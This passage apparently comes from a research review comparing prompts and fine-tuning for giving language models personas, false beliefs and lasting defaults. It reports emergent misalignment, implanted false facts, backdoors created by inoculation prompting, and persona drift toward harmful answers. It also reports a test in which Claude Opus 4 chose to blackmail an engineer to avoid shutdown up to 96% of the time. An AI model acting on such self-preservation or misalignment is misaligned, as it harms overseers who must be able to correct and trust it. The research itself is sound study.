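| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning without a tag scored higher on depth than examples in a prompt, as the researchers had said, but a short system prompt scored higher still. That score is hard to interpret because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer every question in character. If the model stayed in character under pressure, it may just have been following that instruction. When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", depth fell to 0.85 and value drift to 0.18. The results also varied by model, and with a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama.

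Researchers can also look for signs of belief in a model's activations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained simple classifiers, called truth probes, to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. They gave models the personas of historical figures and tested claims that are false but that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert such a claim, asked whether it was sure, and counted how often it defended the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training:

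| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the persona's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The last row concerns different claims from the first two. Its shift was measured on false statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, while its other figures cover a wider range of statements.

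Prompts and examples also made the models speak as the historical figures while barely changing how the probes classified the claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona's answers had just as little effect on the probes' classifications, so changing the weights does not by itself make a persona more than role-play. The system prompt scored 0.86, fine-tuning 0.93 and 32 examples 0.46 on a measure of how selectively each method favored false claims the persona would believe over other false claims.

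Emergent misalignment was different. The trained Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but it defended misaligned falsehoods more often than true statements (56% versus 35%). A historical persona trained with the same method and amount of data changed the probe less, so more training doesn't explain the difference.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect how plausible a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The fine-tuned historical personas also had a system prompt during testing, so their scores do not isolate the effect of training. The researchers tested for emergent misalignment only in fine-tuned models. The obvious next step is to run the same tests on a model that became misaligned from examples in its prompt. If that model also defended its false claims and its probe scores shifted as much, the role-play objection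 would be much weaker.

Trained personas are not always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved just as harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems, so it is hard to say which persona they had taken on.

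### Why the bird names failed

Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt change a model's character only if they point to a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data. Facts about a famous person point to such a persona, while bird names, cities and dishes do not. In the log-odds model, the prior for a 19th-century persona might be too low for 90 examples to overcome.

But these models can clearly adopt a 19th-century persona. A system prompt was enough to make Llama speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, and a small amount of training on bird names brought out such a persona in GPT-4.1. A prompt full of old bird names may fail to do the same because the model can simply infer that the user wants old bird names.

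Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before seeing any examples, a prompted model assigns the following probabilities:

| Explanation | Before the examples | After many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant, modern names | 90% | about 0% |
| Modern assistant, old names for birds only | 9.9% | 99% |
| 19th-century persona | 0.1% | 1% |

The examples rule out the first explanation but fit the other two equally well, so the probability of the 19th-century persona can never rise above 1%, however many bird names are added. If training reversed the priors of those two explanations, the same examples would produce a 19th-century persona 99% of the time.

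Unlike the bird names, the Hitler facts cover music, family, birthplace and daily habits, and no narrow rule explains them all as simply as a single person does. If this is right, a few varied examples in a prompt should change the model's character where 90 bird names failed to. Researchers could test this by mixing old bird names with answers that describe the telegraph as new or say the US has 38 states. They could also try more bird names, since the trained model was shown 208 examples three times each and the prompts contained at most 90. Under my invented priors, only the varied examples would work.

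On this account, prompts and training both update probabilities over personas, but an example need not have the same effect in both. Bigelow and colleagues' formula compares two alternatives, while the bird names require at least three. The formula may also leave out changes that training makes to the personas themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. A prompt that only selected a malicious persona would not reproduce that damage.

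### How much depends on pretraining

These experiments suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out personas that the model already learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning they are compared with may do the same. For the bird names, Betley and colleagues used LoRA on a small dataset, which they argue probably left the model close to its original set of internal representations. If so, a limit set by pretraining would apply to this kind of fine-tuning as well as to prompts.

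A model's behavior after harmful fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning data as well as on pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. The activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. Training the same model on different datasets also produced different patterns of misaligned answers.

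*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests the role of pretraining more directly by training small models from scratch on synthetic tasks. Between 32.5% and 100% of the pretraining data showed the tasks done in a misaligned way. This share had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning for an easy task, but for a hard task the spread seemed to depend on earlier exposure. Since the share was never below about a third, the experiment does not show what happens when pretraining contains no such behavior.

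Researchers looking for a persona that training can produce and a prompt cannot would need one absent from pretraining, such as an invented character with unfamiliar values and habits. They could train one model on thousands of the character's answers and give another a detailed written description. The description might still be enough if the character combined traits the model already understood. If the character's habits were arbitrary and numerous, the prompt would have to list them, and prompt length would again be the limit.

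## Whether a prompt can hold as firmly as training

Even if a prompt can bring out a character, the character may not last. People often say that only training gives a model defaults that hold in every conversation. They may mean that a trained behavior appears without any text to prompt it, that it continues despite text that discourages it, or that it lasts through a long conversation.

### Defaults made of text

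A developer can insert the same system prompt into every conversation, and the resulting behavior will seem permanent to users, even though a behavior that depends on a system prompt is by definition not a default. Stored memory can have the same effect. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes digital twins that each have a record of their identity, speaking style and recent commitments. A separate program updates the record every ten turns by default, and the model reads it along with the latest messages instead of the whole conversation.

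This only works if the software inserts the text. In February 2026, a personal assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul. It told its user that it could not message him on Discord, the chat service they were using, and it referred to Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the failure to the harness, the software that assembles the model's context. The harness included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there.

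Fraile Navarro then tested both conditions. The agent went through 1 to 15 automated check-ins before its user sent a message. It responded normally in all 20 sessions when the harness sent the persona on every turn, but failed in 37 of 40 when the harness sent it only at the start. For example, it treated the message as meant for someone else, or replied only with the code for a completed check-in. Restoring the persona fixed the problem in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

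Agents that lost the text showed no confusion about their identity in any of the 20 sessions where they had just chatted in character with a person, presumably because they could continue the pattern of their own earlier replies. But a lost persona could also be hard to notice, because in some sessions the conversation seemed to return to normal after the user corrected the agent. When asked who they were, 17 of 18 such agents identified as Claude and only 1 still spoke as Paul. All 17 agents that had received the persona throughout spoke as Paul.

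This shows the advantage of a trained default, which remains when the text is missing. However, the experiment does not completely isolate that default, because the harness still sent its own 27,478-character system prompt, which may have encouraged the agent to identify as Claude.

The missing part of the prompt was about 17,000 characters long, or roughly 4,300 tokens. Text of that length takes up context on every turn, and whoever runs the harness can change or remove the behavior by editing the text, without changing the model. A trained default stays with the weights wherever they are run, though anyone who can fine-tune the weights can change it.

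A prompted default may also be harder to keep secret. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. A developer can ask a model not to reveal its prompt, but the model then has to keep following that instruction when users press it.

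### Resistance to contrary text

False facts are a good way to test how well a behavior resists pressure, because the model's other knowledge gives it reasons to abandon them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts. Some were plausible events from after the model's training data ended, while others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods:

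- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit calculated a change to the weights that replaced one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The model trained with LoRA on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents for each fact contained about 20 million tokens.

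The prompted and document-trained models both applied most of the facts to related tasks. For example, a model that accepted the baking temperature might use 450°F in code for a smart oven. The directly edited models often learned one aspect of a fact but did poorly on such tasks.

The prompted models were much worse at keeping the false fact under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find errors in text that contained the fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. The document-trained models kept it less reliably when it contradicted basic science. Longer reasoning made little difference to a document-trained Qwen model, which changed its position midway no more than 10%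 of the time.

The evidence from inside the models is less clear. Standard truth probes classified most of the false facts as true in both the prompted and the document-trained models, so by this measure prompting had worked too. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to look for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible document-trained facts, including all of those about events after the training data ended.

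Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompted models do not genuinely believe the facts. This may be right, but some of the difference between prompted and document-trained models could come from the tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. A prompted model can comply by ignoring its system prompt and answering from pretraining, but fine-tuning has altered the knowledge that a document-trained model would fall back on.

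Training also had side effects. Models trained on the invented documents tended to bring up their false facts in unrelated answers, and often revealed them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, so training doesn't always keep a fact secret either. The web pages and a special marker at the start of each invented document reduced the unwanted mentions. Sutradhar and Roger found that training Qwen3-8B on a single false fact also made it worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

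Studies of character have found a similar advantage for training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters into three small models. The characters included a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hid harm in helpful-sounding advice. The researchers trained each model first on preferred answers from a larger model, which had the character's description in its system prompt, and then on the small model's own reflections. Each small model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations per character. Sturgeon and colleagues later used the same method for their historical figures.

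To test resistance, the researchers added instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its real identity. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer, and it did best on average with the trained models. Models given system prompts often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

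In another test, the original model gave an ordinary answer and the trained model then continued the conversation. The first two columns of results below show how well the classifier recognized the character in the continuation, where 1 is perfect. The last two come from a separate comparison and show how often a judge model found the trained model's answers more coherent than the alternative.

| Model | Without reflections | Full training | Preferred to prompting | Preferred to steering |
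|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

Gemma's result against prompting is close to even, given a standard error of about six points. The first two columns show that the kind of training matters, since the models kept their characters much better when they were also trained on the reflections.

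But asking a model to answer as its real self favors training, because it asks for the model's default. A trained character can become that default, while a prompted character is by definition a departure from it. A prompt can also prepare the model for the challenge. When Berczi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer every question as Voldemort, it stayed in character more consistently than their fine-tuned versions, even when users asked it to drop the role.

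How firmly a prompt holds also depends on how training taught the model to treat prompts. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag in the system prompt. After training, they put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

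Part of this increase came from models no longer mentioning the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without mentioning the prompt. The specially trained model also gave in to a user's objections more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Still, the experiment shows that one round of training can make many later prompts hold more firmly, so results for today's models may not show how firmly prompts can hold in general.

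### Long conversations

A prompted character can fade even if nobody challenges it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The system prompt describing the character stayed in context throughout, and every conversation fit comfortably within the model's limit. The models still gradually behaved less like the character and more as they do without a persona. This happened faster when users asked for ordinary help, such as a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. As the characters faded, the models also refused harmful requests more often, as they would have by default.

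These conversations were unusually long, but drift can begin much sooner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that the system prompt gets less attention as the conversation grows. The theorems by Yu and colleagues describe the same dilution, though the length at which it matters depends on the model's weights.

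If this explanation is right, fine-tuned characters should last longer, because they do not depend on a distant piece of text. *Point of Order* (2025) offers some evidence from simulated public meetings, measuring how recognizable each speaker was early and late in a simulation. On average, recognizability changed by 0.128 for models that only had a prompt and by 0.080 for fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuned models changed less in only 12 of 18 comparisons, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about 12% of the time. Some fine-tuned characters also changed by becoming more recognizable, which is not the drift that worries developers.

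The assistant character that developers train into their models can drift as well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three open models that runs from the usual assistant to very different characters, such as ghosts and bards. They tracked the models' positions along it in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users and no system prompt. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. They were also more likely to answer harmful questions when they were further from the assistant end.

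A model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on how far the model has already drifted, so the drift does not seem to come mainly from the length of the conversation. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

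In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in real coding sessions, the longest with thousands of steps. They copied the context at different points and asked each model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. In tests with one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless text of the same length. The change usually appeared early and did not grow steadily.

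Newer models vary widely. In tests from September 2026, Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Fable 5.1 was in between. But these figures depend heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed on whether the average change was positive or negative. Choosing Python is also a mild departure from the assistant character, so the scores don't show that a model has become less safe.

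A reminder of about 78 tokens brought back the usual answers in nearly every model. It told the model outright that it had no aesthetic preferences, so its success on questions about preferences is unsurprising. Repeating the original instructions also worked. Developers can therefore use text to restore a trained default, just as they can repeat a system prompt to maintain a prompted default.

### Training that does not produce a default

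Training can put a behavior into the weights without making it a default. Suppose every training example begins with a prompt P. Training then directly shapes f(θ′, Px), the model's behavior with the prompt. The model's default is f(θ′, x), its behavior without the prompt, and the trained behavior may or may not carry over to it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use this difference to keep unwanted behaviors from becoming defaults. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both behaviors. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and removed the prompt afterward. The model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

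The same technique almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including insecure code. During training, the system prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without that prompt, the trained model still wrote insecure code, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions.

The likely reason is that training changes little when the context already makes the answer likely, an explanation Lampinen and colleagues gave for a related effect. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Training prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

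However, the unwanted behavior does not disappear. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still make the model broadly misaligned, even though that prompt had not appeared in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an unwanted trait could return if a new prompt shared keywords with the training prompt, copied its structure or even negated it, so training had in effect created an unintended backdoor.

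Riché and colleagues had fewer such problems when they replaced the training prompt with a LoRA add-on that produced the unwanted trait, then removed the add-on after training. This also worked for traits that a prompt could not bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, and the use of a cipher that shifts each letter by a different amount. Their model could not use the cipher when instructed to, but it learned to use it imperfectly from 50,000 examples. The cipher is a rare case in which training produced a behavior that prompting did not, though they did not report a thorough search for a better prompt.

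Developers often have the opposite problem, in which a good behavior they want as a default does not spread beyond the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. A shorter Anthropic post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model has done so in this test since Haiku 4.5.

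One successful approach was to train Claude on conversations in which the user, not Claude, faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, says that three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Training on good responses alone reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while including the ethical reasoning behind the responses reduced it to 3%. Training directly on cases like the test improved Claude's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

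But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some training can generalize widely even if most does not. A perfect score on one test also can't show that a behavior holds in every conversation.

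### Differences of kind and of degree

Prompting and training differ in kind in whether the behavior needs text in the context, and deleting the text tests this. But the formal definition of reach assumes that the prompt is always present, so this difference does not affect whether a prompt can reproduce a trained model's answers.

Prompted and trained behaviors seem to differ more in degree than in kind in how well they resist change and how long they last. Trained characters drift, and examples of normal behavior can weaken them, though less so after longer fine-tuning. Some trained backdoors survive a great deal of further training, but this shows resistance to new weight updates rather than to text.

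A difference of degree between prompting and training can look like a difference of kind if the trained behavior starts out more likely, as with the counter-examples to the Hitler persona. If an argument lowers the log odds of both behaviors by 4, a prompted behavior that appeared 95% of the time falls to 26%, while a trained one that appeared 99.9% of the time falls only to 95%.

A fair comparison would therefore start with prompted and trained versions of the same model that show the behavior equally often. Researchers would need thousands of replies to match them, since a rate of 99.9% means one exception in a thousand. The prompt should warn the model about likely challenges, and one prompted version should receive the prompt again every few turns. They would then add increasing amounts of contrary text and, in a separate test, of unrelated conversation, and measure how far the log odds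 of the behavior fell.

If the trained version also stopped showing the behavior, but only after more contrary text than the prompted version needed, the difference would be one of degree. If the log odds of the behavior leveled off in the trained version but kept falling in the best prompted version, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. It would also be evidence of a difference in kind if the prompted version drifted during unrelated conversation and even frequent repetition of the prompt could not stop it.
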